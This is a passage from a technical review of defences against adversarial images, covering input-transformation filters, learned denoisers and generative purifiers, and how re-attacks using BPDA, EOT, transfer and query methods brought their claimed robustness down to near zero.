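Guesmi and Shafique also checked for obfuscated gradients and found gradients of normal size and a smooth loss surface around an image. To plot that surface, they averaged 128 draws per point, while the main attack used five per step. They plotted it along only two random directions, so the loss could still rise steeply in the direction an attack would find.

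All these figures come from DRIFT's designers, and it is unclear whether anyone else has attacked it. A sufficient test would keep ε at 4/255, average the exact gradients through all four filters at every step, and maximise the margin in the averaged raw scores. It would use momentum and several restarts, and continue past a thousand steps if accuracy was still falling. An attack without gradients, run against the same average, would help show whether the gradients were misleading. The tester could then run each final image through all four filters and report the exact average accuracy over the filters and the exact share of images classified correctly with all four. The second figure matters if an attacker can resubmit an image until the system picks a filter that fails.

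## Five image transformations tested against attackers unaware of them

JPEG compression leaves an attacker without a usable gradient, and random resizing makes the gradient noisy. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to get both effects from one filter. They tested more thoroughly than most designers of the time, using ImageNet photographs, four attacks, a range of attack strengths and several networks. But the attacker in their main tests did not know there was a filter, and accuracy fell to zero when other researchers tested attackers who did.

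### The five filters

Three of the filters are simple. Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. Bit-depth reduction keeps 3 bits per colour, or eight levels. The third compresses the image as a JPEG at quality 75.

The fourth, total variance minimisation, drops about half of the pixels at random and looks for the smoothest image $z$ that still roughly matches the rest:

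$$\min_z\ \|m\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the filter kept a value and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies value by value. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ is the sum of the L2 distances between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns in each colour channel. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. They expected the filter to remove adversarial perturbations because these tend to be small and localised.

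The formula also implies that the filter cannot remove a uniform shift. If an attacker adds the same amount to every pixel, the total variation does not change, and the rebuilt image shifts by exactly that amount. A shift confined to one large region adds variation only along the region's border. Broad perturbations therefore pass through the filter more easily than fine-grained ones, as with JPEG.

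Image quilting, the fifth filter, rebuilds the whole image from a collection of a million 5-by-5 patches cut from clean ImageNet training photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain. For each position on a grid, it uses either the most similar patch in the collection or one chosen at random from the ten most similar. Where patches overlap, it cuts along a seam chosen to hide the join.

The filter builds the quilted image entirely from clean patches, but the attacker still influences which patches it picks. If each patch were a single pixel and the collection held only the values 0.40 and 0.50, the filter would replace an input of 0.44 with 0.40 and an input of 0.46 with 0.50. A difference of 0.02 in the input would become a difference of 0.10 in the output. A full image needs about 2,000 patches even without overlap, so the attacker has many such choices to influence.

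### The attacks and how they reached full strength

Guo and colleagues computed their attacks on ResNet-50, a standard network, and aimed for any wrong class. They measured strength as normalised L2 distance, the length of the change divided by the length of the image:

$$\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\|x\|_2},$$

averaged over the images. One of their illustrations has an I-FGSM change of 0.03 per pixel value and a normalised distance of 0.075. On that scale, a distance of 0.01 is about one of the 255 brightness steps per value, and 0.06 is about six.

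Two of the attacks were FGSM and I-FGSM with ten steps. The third, DeepFool, treats the classifier as linear near the current image and jumps to where the decision boundary would then lie. With two classes and a score $h$ whose sign gives the class, one jump is

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{h(x)}{\|\nabla h(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla h(x).$$

For the four-pixel classifier without its filter, the score is 0.1 and the squared length of the gradient is 26, so one jump of length 0.0196 lands exactly on the boundary. Real networks are nonlinear, so the attack has to repeat the jump. Guo and colleagues used five jumps and multiplied each by a factor to get larger changes.

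The fourth attack was Carlini-Wagner L2 with κ = 0, which stops at the decision boundary. To test larger changes to the image, the researchers multiplied the finished perturbation by a factor of at least 1.

Enlarging a perturbation can never beat the best perturbation of the same size, because the enlarged one is among the candidates. With a linear two-class model it would match the best, since the shortest way to the boundary is also the best direction at every distance, but with a neural network it may not. For example, the network might misclassify the image in the nearest direction only at distances between 0.5 and 1.5. Enlarging the shortest perturbation four times would then move the image to a distance of 2, where the network classifies it correctly again. In another direction, errors might begin at 0.8 and continue without a break. An attack that searched within a distance of 2 could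 find that direction, and its perturbation would still work after a filter had removed half of it. Enlarging also pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1, and clipping them back weakens the perturbation.

### Results in three settings

In the first test, Guo and colleagues put the filters in front of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. The attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the filters, a setting they call grey-box. Without a filter, FGSM succeeded 80–90% of the time and the other attacks nearly always did. With cropping, the network classified 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, and with total variance minimisation or quilting 30–40%. The upper limit was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images. Cropping had an advantage here because the network had trained on random crops but not on the other filters' output.

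For the second test, they trained a new network on the output of each filter and gave it the same attacked images. The attacker now knew neither the filter nor the new network, so this was a transfer attack, which they call black-box. Quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks even at a distance close to 0.08. This figure must be a share of attacks rather than an accuracy, because the network trained for quilting classified only about 70% of clean images correctly. The best system combined cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting with a different network architecture, and kept about 71% accuracy against all four attacks, a loss of at most 6%.

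In the third test, the attacker used the new networks' own weights. Guo and colleagues call this test grey-box in their outline and white-box where they report it, with an attacker who knows the filters. However, all four attacks need a gradient, and they describe no way of getting one through total variance minimisation or quilting. The attacks therefore probably ran on the retrained networks without the filters. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did poorly, while the other three filters kept up to 50% accuracy. These are the results at a distance of about 0.06, next to those for ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on FGSM images made with several networks:

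| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| I-FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

Guo and colleagues concluded from the DeepFool row that their defences were 18 to 24 times as robust as the adversarially trained network. But that network has no filter, so an attack that uses its weights targets the whole system. If the other attacks did leave out the filters, the table compares a white-box test of one defence with tests of three others in which the attacker was unaware of the defence.

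The results for total variance minimisation should also have raised doubts, because FGSM did more damage than any of the three iterative attacks, as it had with feature squeezing and SHIELD.

Guo and colleagues were confident in the two new filters because they thought an attacker would have trouble differentiating through them. They thought a median filter would probably be weak, since gradients can pass through it, and concluded that a strong input-transformation defense "should, therefore, be non-differentiable and randomized." Quilting includes a discrete choice of patch and a seam-cutting step, which both obstruct gradients. They argued that randomness forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works for a distribution of filtered images.

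### The re-attack

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the favourable result. On Inception-v3, the strongest filters kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalised distance of 0.01 against the original kind of attack. They then attacked each filter with its workings taken into account:

| Filter | Obstacle for the attacker | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random | EOT |
| 3-bit colour | No usable gradient | BPDA with the identity |
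| JPEG | No usable gradient | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variance minimisation | Both | EOT and BPDA |
| Quilting | Both | EOT and BPDA |

The new attack reduced accuracy with the strongest filter to 0%. The distance was still 0.01, the smallest in the original tests and a sixth of the distance in the table of results above. Athalye and colleagues assigned a random target class to each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, and the network chose the target class every time. This task was harder than the one in the original tests, where any wrong class counted as a success, but the new attack still did better.

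The study gives the budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the summary of results. Only the smaller figure is consistent with a normalised distance of 0.01. At that distance, a change of 0.05 would require an image with a root-mean-square value of 5, but pixel values cannot exceed 1.

BPDA and EOT each deal with one of the two obstacles, so a filter that combined both obstacles was still vulnerable. Both methods introduce errors, but here the errors were small enough for the attack to converge. Athalye and colleagues did not report an attack on the combination of filters that had reached 71%. They relied on the finding of He and colleagues that an ensemble of weak defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

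### A false claim or a narrow one?

The re-attack doesn't contradict the grey-box figures. It uses the filter, and Guo and colleagues stated that their grey-box attacker was unaware of the defence. Even for such attackers, the figures are only upper estimates, because someone who had never heard of quilting could still have raised κ or searched at the full distance instead of enlarging a small perturbation.

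Guo and colleagues set out to build defences that would withstand attackers who had information about them, and they criticised rival methods for violating Kerckhoffs's principle. They also argued that a complex, random filter without a derivative would be hard to attack even for someone who knew both the filter and the classifier. Athalye and colleagues disproved this broader claim by showing that such an attacker could succeed on every image at the smallest distance tested. It was fair of them to count Guo and colleagues' paper among those claiming white-box robustness, even though its main results came from tests against weaker attackers.

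After an exchange with the designers of quilting, Athalye and colleagues added that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process. A defender could treat the patch collection as a secret key and replace it if it leaked, which would respect Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker would then build a substitute collection from other photographs and hope that the perturbation transfers. Neither paper reports such a test, so it is unknown how much protection a secret collection would give. There is little reason to expect much, because quilting's designers measured low accuracy even without an attack computed through the filter.

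### The other defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's paper had set for the attacker. The other two used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce their claimed robustness.

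Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows that a weak attack can also undermine adversarial training, because a network that learns to resist it may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers had to invent an attack for these discrete inputs, and they used it both to train and to test a CIFAR-10 network, reporting 80% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger attack, BPDA, to reduce accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

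### ME-Net: dropping pixels again

A year later, *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) again dropped random pixels and rebuilt the image. It rebuilds the image to have low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns combine to produce it, whereas total variance minimisation rebuilds it to be smooth. Photographs are close to low rank. For 90% of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five such patterns capture at least 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared values), although each image has 32 rows.

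One version of the filter looks for the matrix $\hat M$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat M}\ \|\hat M\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat M_{ij}\approx X_{ij}\ \text{for every pixel it kept.}$$

The nuclear norm $\|\hat M\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each pattern contributes. Keeping this sum small favours low rank. A much faster version, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), discards the small singular values. The classifier trains on ten masked and rebuilt copies of each image. At test time, the filter draws one random mask.

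Yang and colleagues knew about the 2018 re-attack and tested ME-Net with BPDA, using the identity function in the backward pass, for 1,000 steps with perturbations of up to 8/255. ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own implementation of total variance minimisation kept 0.4% after only 100 steps, which supports the finding of the earlier re-attack, made on a different dataset. ME-Net combined with adversarial training reached 52.8%, against 45.0% for adversarial training alone on the same kind of network. They attributed ME-Net's results to its emphasis on global structure.

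They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One computes a perturbation for the rebuilt image and applies it to the original. The other restricts the gradient to the image's main row and column patterns. ME-Net kept 41.5% and 64.9% accuracy under these attacks, so neither was stronger than plain BPDA. An attack designed for one defence adds no evidence of robustness if it does worse than a general attack.

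Tramèr and colleagues found a gap in the evaluation. It handled the missing derivative but did not average over random masks within each step. Restarting the attack from other points, as the original tests had done, does not help if every run follows gradients that are too noisy. They obtained the USVT models from the designers and reran BPDA for 200 steps, first with one mask per step and then with 40:

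| Model | One mask per step | 40 masks per step |
|---|---|---|
| USVT | 35% | 15% |
| USVT with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same attack with averaging reduced accuracy to 13% on a nuclear-norm model that Tramèr and colleagues trained themselves. The adversarially trained version did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives over 40% on this architecture. They think the attack used in training was probably too weak, the same fault as in thermometer encoding.

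The step size may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding of Gao and colleagues that one random draw per step can be enough if there are many steps. The original test of ME-Net ran for 1,000 steps, but Yang and colleagues moved each value by 2/255 at a time within a budget of 8/255, so four steps the wrong way could undo a full-size change. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a gradient from one draw has the right sign 54% of the time. A pixel value then moves back and forth across the allowed range, and its average shift settles at about a quarter of the budget, however long the attack runs. With 40 draws per step, the sign is right 74% of the time, and the average shift is about 86% of the budget. One draw per step would also reach about 86% if each step were a tenth of the size, and 1,000 steps would be enough to get there. The calculation assumes that the gradient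 stays the same throughout, so it shows only that the large steps could have wasted most of the effort.

Tramèr and colleagues also asked why accuracy stopped at 15% instead of falling to zero. They found that USVT, which was supposed to rebuild the masked images, returned them nearly unchanged. Using the exact derivative of the masking step, and BPDA only for the rebuilding, made the attack slightly weaker. When they removed the filter and attacked the classifier directly at 8/255, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on attacked images. Most of the remaining robustness seems to have come from training on masked images, with the filter itself adding little at test time.

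## A learned denoiser tested with transferred attacks

Total variance minimisation and ME-Net rebuild an image using hand-designed rules, such as favouring smoothness or low rank. A neural network can instead learn from examples to remove what an attack adds to an image. A filter of this kind won a public competition in 2017, in which none of the attackers had access to it. The following year, two groups computed gradients through the filter and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

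### Matching features instead of pixels

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, started with a network $D$ that receives an attacked image $x'$ and predicts the perturbation. The filter subtracts the prediction:

$$g(x') = x' - D(x').$$

$D$ was first trained to make its output as close as possible to the clean image, pixel by pixel. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, this filter cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, but accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without a filter. The small remaining error grew from layer to layer in the classifier, until near the output it was almost as large as for the unfiltered image. The filter had presumably removed the visible speckle and left the part aligned with the classifier's weights.

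So they changed the training objective. Let $f_l(x)$ be the output of layer $l$ of the classifier. The new loss compares the clean image with the filtered one at that layer:

$$\big\|f_l(g(x')) - f_l(x)\big\|_1.$$

Training changes only the denoiser's weights, not the classifier's. Liao and colleagues tried setting $l$ to the last convolutional layer and to the raw scores, and called the result a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). They trained it on 210,000 attacked images, which they made from 30,000 photographs using FGSM and short runs of I-FGSM on three networks.

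The trained filter's output is further from the original image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image was. Liao and colleagues concluded that the filter removes some of the perturbation and adds a helpful one of its own. A filter trained with one network protected a second network almost as well as a filter trained for that second network, and it also worked on classes left out of its training.

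These are their results on ImageNet with Inception-v3 as the classifier:

| Defence | Clean | Attack on the bare classifier, 4/255 | Same, 16/255 | Attack on Inception-v4, 4/255 | Same, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
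| HGD, raw scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Liao and colleagues call the first two attacks, FGSM and four-step I-FGSM on Inception-v3, white-box, but they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. Both were close to the attacks used to train the denoiser. The attacks on Inception-v4 were not used in training, but at 4/255 they lowered even the undefended network's accuracy by only 15 points, so a filter had little accuracy to restore.

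A variant trained directly on the classification loss was more accurate on images attacked at 4/255 (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%). Because the attack raised accuracy, this result is not evidence that the variant resists attacks. One possible explanation for the increase is label leaking, in which an attack computed from the correct label leaves a trace of that label in the image.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

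*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter, external test: a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted programs that were untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defended classifiers. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, then ran every defence on the resulting images.

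For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 at random and passed it to the attack program, which had 500 seconds to process the batch. They projected each finished image back into the budget, so exceeding it gave no advantage. Attack programs could not query the defences or inspect their weights, so they had to rely on transfer. Teams got some feedback from three development rounds before the final.

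A defence $d$ earned a point for each correct answer, and its score was its average accuracy over the set $A$ of valid attacks and the $N$ images $I_k$ with labels $y_k$:

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big].$$

Afterwards, the organisers also worked out each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most.

| Defence | Rank of 107 | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
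|---|---|---|---|
| HGD, four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Entry by Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Baseline, ensemble adversarial training | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

At least one attacker with no access to the winning system therefore caused errors on 88% of the images. Judging by the winner's raw score, 145 attacks counted toward its average, so an attack that cut its accuracy from 95% to 12% lowered the average by only about 0.6 points. Many of the other attacks were weak. The organisers' own FGSM baseline ranked 44th among the 91 untargeted entries, so about half of them did no better than a single gradient step. Another 65 entries were targeted attacks, which the organisers describe as much weaker than untargeted ones.

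The 95.3% is also hard to compare with results on ordinary ImageNet images. The organisers labelled their photographs with a pretrained classifier and checked the labels by hand, which favours pictures that such networks classify correctly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports 97.9% accuracy for the baseline network on the clean competition images, about 20 points above Inception-v3's accuracy on the standard ones.

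Kurakin and colleagues say the contest imitates real security better than a test by a defence's own designers does, and they are surely right, because the attackers wanted to win. But the ranking, like the average detection rates for feature squeezing, rewarded doing well against the typical attack.

### How a transfer attack works

In a transfer attack, the attacker first chooses surrogates, which are substitute networks whose weights the attacker has. Anyone can download several for ImageNet classifiers. The attacker then runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogates, within the budget and without any feedback from the target, and sends the finished image to the target.

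With several surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_K$, the attacker can average their raw scores and attack the average:

$$F(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x),\qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. The team that won the defense track with HGD also won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack used eight networks, four of them adversarially trained.

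The strongest white-box attack is often a poor transfer attack. I-FGSM follows one surrogate's loss so closely that the result may work on that surrogate alone, while FGSM takes a single step and often doesn't fool even the surrogate. The winning team's remedy, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced, keeps a running sum $m$ of past gradients:

$$m^{t+1}=\mu\, m^t+\frac{\nabla_x L(F(x^t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(F(x^t),y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1}).$$

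Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm puts the gradients on the same scale, so no single step dominates the sum. A direction that helps at only one step tends to cancel out. The team set μ to 1, which gives every past gradient equal weight, and ran ten steps of size ε/10, so the total perturbation cannot exceed the budget.

A second method changes the input at random while the attack runs. Let $R$ be an operation that resizes and pads the image with a given probability and otherwise leaves it alone. The attack replaces the gradient above with

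$$\nabla_x L\big(F(R(x^t)),y\big)$$

and draws a new $R$ at each step. The perturbation then has to work at several sizes and positions, which makes it less dependent on the details of one network.

### Smoothing the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, took aim at defences that had held up well against transfer, HGD among them. They proposed maximising the loss over many shifted copies of the image at once:

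$$\max_{x'}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,L\big(F(T_{ij}(x')),y\big).$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and larger shifts get smaller weights $w_{ij}$. With shifts of up to seven pixels, this needs 225 gradients per step. To avoid the cost, Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is nearly the same as at the original. The attacker then needs only one gradient, shifted back by each amount and averaged, which is the same as blurring it with a kernel $W$ made of the weights:

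$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x),y)\big)=W*\nabla_x L(F(x),y).$$

The attack uses the blurred gradient wherever FGSM or the momentum method would use the ordinary one. For FGSM, the update becomes

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x L(F(x),y)\big).$$

Dong and colleagues settled on a Gaussian kernel 15 pixels wide, since success stopped rising beyond that size.

The proposed explanation is based on maps of which parts of an image matter most to a network's answer. These maps were similar across ordinary networks but different for four defended systems, including HGD and random resizing. A perturbation computed on an ordinary network depends on the regions that network relies on, so it may have little effect on a target that relies on other regions. Averaging over shifts is supposed to reduce this dependence.

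This can be only part of the explanation. The kernel moves the gradient by at most seven pixels in an image about 300 pixels wide, which is too little to move a perturbation to another part of an object. The derivation also has a gap. Dong and colleagues justify their approximation by saying that convolutional networks respond almost identically to slightly shifted images. But if shifting the image left the loss exactly unchanged, the averaged loss would equal the ordinary loss, so its gradient would be the ordinary gradient, without any blurring.

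What the method certainly does is remove fine detail from the perturbation, and filters remove fine detail too. The earlier four-pixel example makes the connection clear. Extend it to a long row of pixels with weights that alternate between 3 and −2, and keep the filter that averages pixels in pairs. An oblivious sign step moves neighbours in opposite directions, and the filter cancels it. Now blur the gradient with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. At a pixel with weight 3, the result is

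$$\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac14\cdot(-2)+\tfrac14\cdot(-2)=0.5,$$

and at a pixel with weight −2 it is $\tfrac12\cdot(-2)+\tfrac14\cdot 3+\tfrac14\cdot 3$, also 0.5. Except at the ends of the row, every pixel now moves the same way, which is exactly the step that an attack through the filter would take. The attacker has found it without knowing that there is a filter. The price is that the perturbation is only a fifth as effective against the bare classifier.

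Smoothing an attack's noise could also help it get past HGD, because HGD was trained to remove the noise that FGSM and I-FGSM produce, and blurred noise looks different from anything in its training set. Liao and colleagues themselves wrote that the filter's ability depends on how well the training attacks represent the real ones.

Dong and colleagues report the success rates below for attacks at 16/255, with four ordinary networks as surrogates. An attack succeeds if the defended system gives any wrong answer.

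| Attack on the surrogates | HGD | Random resizing and padding | JPEG | Total variance minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 13.8% | 38.1% | 30.0% |
| FGSM, smoothed | 29.9% | 31.2% | 43.3% | 39.8% |
| Momentum | 38.6% | 32.8% | 67.7% | 50.1% |
| Momentum, smoothed | 73.3% | 68.3% | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Random inputs | 57.7% | 51.7% | 82.5% | 64.1% |
| Random inputs, smoothed | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 79.8% |

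Smoothing adds least against JPEG, which was already weak at this budget. It also helps against adversarially trained networks that have no filter, so getting past a filter cannot be its only benefit. For one of these networks, it raised success with random inputs from 66.0% to 84.8%. Random inputs succeeded 51.7% of the time against the filter built from the same operation, the lowest figure in that row.

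The choice of surrogates matters as much as the attack method. When Dong and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, FGSM fooled HGD 2.1% of the time and the momentum attack 6.9%. So the same filter at the same budget has a robust accuracy of 98% or 17%, depending on the surrogates and method used to compute the transfer attack.

Coarse perturbations also show an advantage in newer work. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) attacks a face-image classifier without access to its internals, using a mask of broad colour and brightness shifts. Small translations, blurring, JPEG compression and brightness changes had little effect on the attack. However, the test used one fixed, mild version of each change, whereas the defence in question would choose its settings at random.

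### Taking the gradient through the filter

HGD is a differentiable network with no rounding step and no random numbers. An attacker who has its weights can therefore run standard PGD through the filter and the classifier, without needing BPDA or EOT.

Uesato and colleagues (2018) tested HGD this way at 2/255. Accuracy was 75% under an attack transferred from the bare classifier and 0% under PGD through both the denoiser and the classifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD at 4/255 using the code and weights released by HGD's designers. Accuracy was again 0%, and in a targeted version of the attack the system gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

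Their note covers a second filter from the same conference, which Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, had designed to have no usable gradient. Pixel deflection picks a pixel at random and overwrites it with another from a small window around it. It does this 100 times, mostly away from the main object, where the classifier depends less on individual pixels. To find the object, it averages maps of the regions that matter for the five likeliest classes, since an attack usually changes the top class but leaves the true one among the five. A wavelet transform then splits the image into patterns of different sizes and positions, and the filter shrinks every coefficient $c$ towards zero by a threshold $\tau$:

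$$c\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(0,|c|-\tau).$$

| Filter | Original attack and budget | Accuracy claimed | Re-test at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | FGSM and I-FGSM, L∞ 4/255 | 75.2% | 0% |
| Pixel deflection | FGSM, L2 0.05 | 81.5% | 0% |
| Pixel deflection | I-FGSM, L2 0.03 | 83.7% | 0% |
| Pixel deflection | Carlini-Wagner, L2 0.04 | 98.0% | 0% |

The budgets match only in the HGD row. Prakash and colleagues measured a normalised L2 distance and tested only images that the classifier originally got right, so they have no figure at 4/255. On the scale Guo and colleagues used, changing every value by 4/255 comes to roughly 0.04, which is within the range of the original tests, so a larger budget doesn't explain the collapse.

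Athalye and Carlini attacked pixel deflection using BPDA for the overwriting step. Because the filter is random, they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen label nine times out of ten. The attack succeeded on 97% of images. Prakash and colleagues had left PGD out of their tests, saying it does not scale well to large images.

In the pixel deflection paper's own tests, the method raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 4.8% to 95.4% even with the wavelet step switched off. This was a warning sign, because pixel deflection changes only about one pixel in a thousand. As with SHIELD, such a small change could undo only an attack that had stopped close to the decision boundary.

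The dispute over HGD was about which attacker to worry about. Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so resistance to black-box attacks matters more. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against an attacker who is unaware of the defence "is not useful", and that even a black-box attacker may know the method and lack only its exact parameters. They added that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

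They were largely right about HGD. A year later, Dong and colleagues fooled it on 82.6% of images without access to it, although at four times the budget. Uesato and colleagues credit the filter with real progress against black-box attacks, which was fair by the standards of 2017. However, the original abstract's claim of greater robustness to white-box attacks has been refuted. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats that claim in its entry on HGD.

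### Reading the result of a transfer test

A transfer test fairly models an attacker without access to the system's internals, and adversarial examples it finds within the budget are as valid as any others. It can also expose obfuscated gradients, which make the optimiser fail but hardly move the decision boundary. A perturbation computed on an undefended surrogate can therefore still cross that boundary. For example, the oblivious attack on the Hyperprior codec was more effective than the white-box one.

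A failed transfer attack is much harder to interpret, because the surrogate may have different adversarial examples from the target. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking beforehand whether the attack would find an adversarial example if it ran forever. An attack on $f(g(x))$ at least optimises the right quantity, but an attack on a surrogate can converge fully and still fail because it optimises a different function. They conclude that a system with no robustness can show any accuracy under transfer, from zero up to its accuracy on clean images. HGD's accuracy under transfer was 75%. The strongest figures Guo and colleagues reported for their five filters also came from transferred attacks.

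Testers can narrow the gap by making the surrogate more like the target. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) describes an attacker who trains a filter similar to the defender's (HGD is one example) and computes the attack through that filter and the classifier together. An attacker who suspects a denoiser would do at least this, but none of the surrogates in the table of success rates includes a denoiser.

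Keeping a system's settings secret does not reliably prevent transfer either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined a file classifier that has public code and is used in Gmail. It found that standard measures such as randomisation did little to stop attacks transferred from the public version, but a defence designed for the purpose reduced them significantly.

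### Attacks that query the whole system

An attacker who can submit images and observe the answers doesn't have to guess what the surrogate should look like. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from pairs of queries. Uesato and colleagues draw vectors $v_i$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and compute

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\delta v_i)-L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i,$$

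where $L$ is the loss of the whole system and $\delta$ is a small distance. Every query passes through the real filter, so the estimate takes account of it even if it has no derivative. On ImageNet at 2/255, JPEG compression kept 15% accuracy under transferred PGD and 0% under this attack. The drawback is cost, since gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient than PGD.

Many systems return only a label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that works on them. It starts from an image altered so heavily that the system already misclassifies it, then moves step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified.

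A query attack can fail to adapt to a filter even though its queries pass through that filter. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found that putting a single preprocessor in front of a classifier made leading query attacks up to seven times less effective. The preprocessors were common steps such as cropping, resizing and JPEG compression, which were not intended as defences.

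A preprocessor maps many different inputs to the same output. Suppose a system shrinks pictures from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224. If the shrinking is linear, at least 95% of the independent directions in which an attacker could change the picture have no effect on what the classifier receives. An attack that explores all directions equally therefore wastes most of its queries. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can make the attack much more effective by searching only among changes that survive it.

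A tester who runs a standard query attack on a filtered system can therefore mistake wasted queries for robustness. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* modified a label-only attack to account for image scaling, a common preprocessing step, when choosing its trial changes, and found most existing defences against scaling attacks ineffective.

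## Purification with generative models and the cost of a full attack

Purification uses a generative model to replace an input with a similar image that has a high probability under the model. HGD learned from attacked images what an attack adds, but a generative model learns only what clean images look like, so the filter might also remove kinds of perturbation its designers did not expect. Recent purifiers run a large network up to a hundred times per image, so an attack through the filter takes a lot of time and computation. The first tests of these purifiers used attacks that needed less computation, and accuracy fell as testers used better ones that needed more.

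### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend was one of the nine defences from 2018 that Athalye and colleagues examined. It uses a network that predicts the probability of each possible pixel value from the preceding pixels. The filter replaces each pixel in turn with the most likely value within a small distance of the original. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because differentiating through such a long chain of choices would take too much computation and the gradient would vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the chain, and accuracy fell to 9% at the same budget.

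Defense-GAN held up better. Its generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the filter searches for the list whose image is closest to the input:

$$g(x)=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2.$$

On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify it. The real search uses gradient descent and often ends at a different $z$, so the filter does not reproduce the adversarial image. Their BPDA attack on the real filter succeeded only 45% of the time, so they counted the defence as partly broken. The remaining protection seems to come from the search's errors, and a better search might remove it.

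### How DiffPure works

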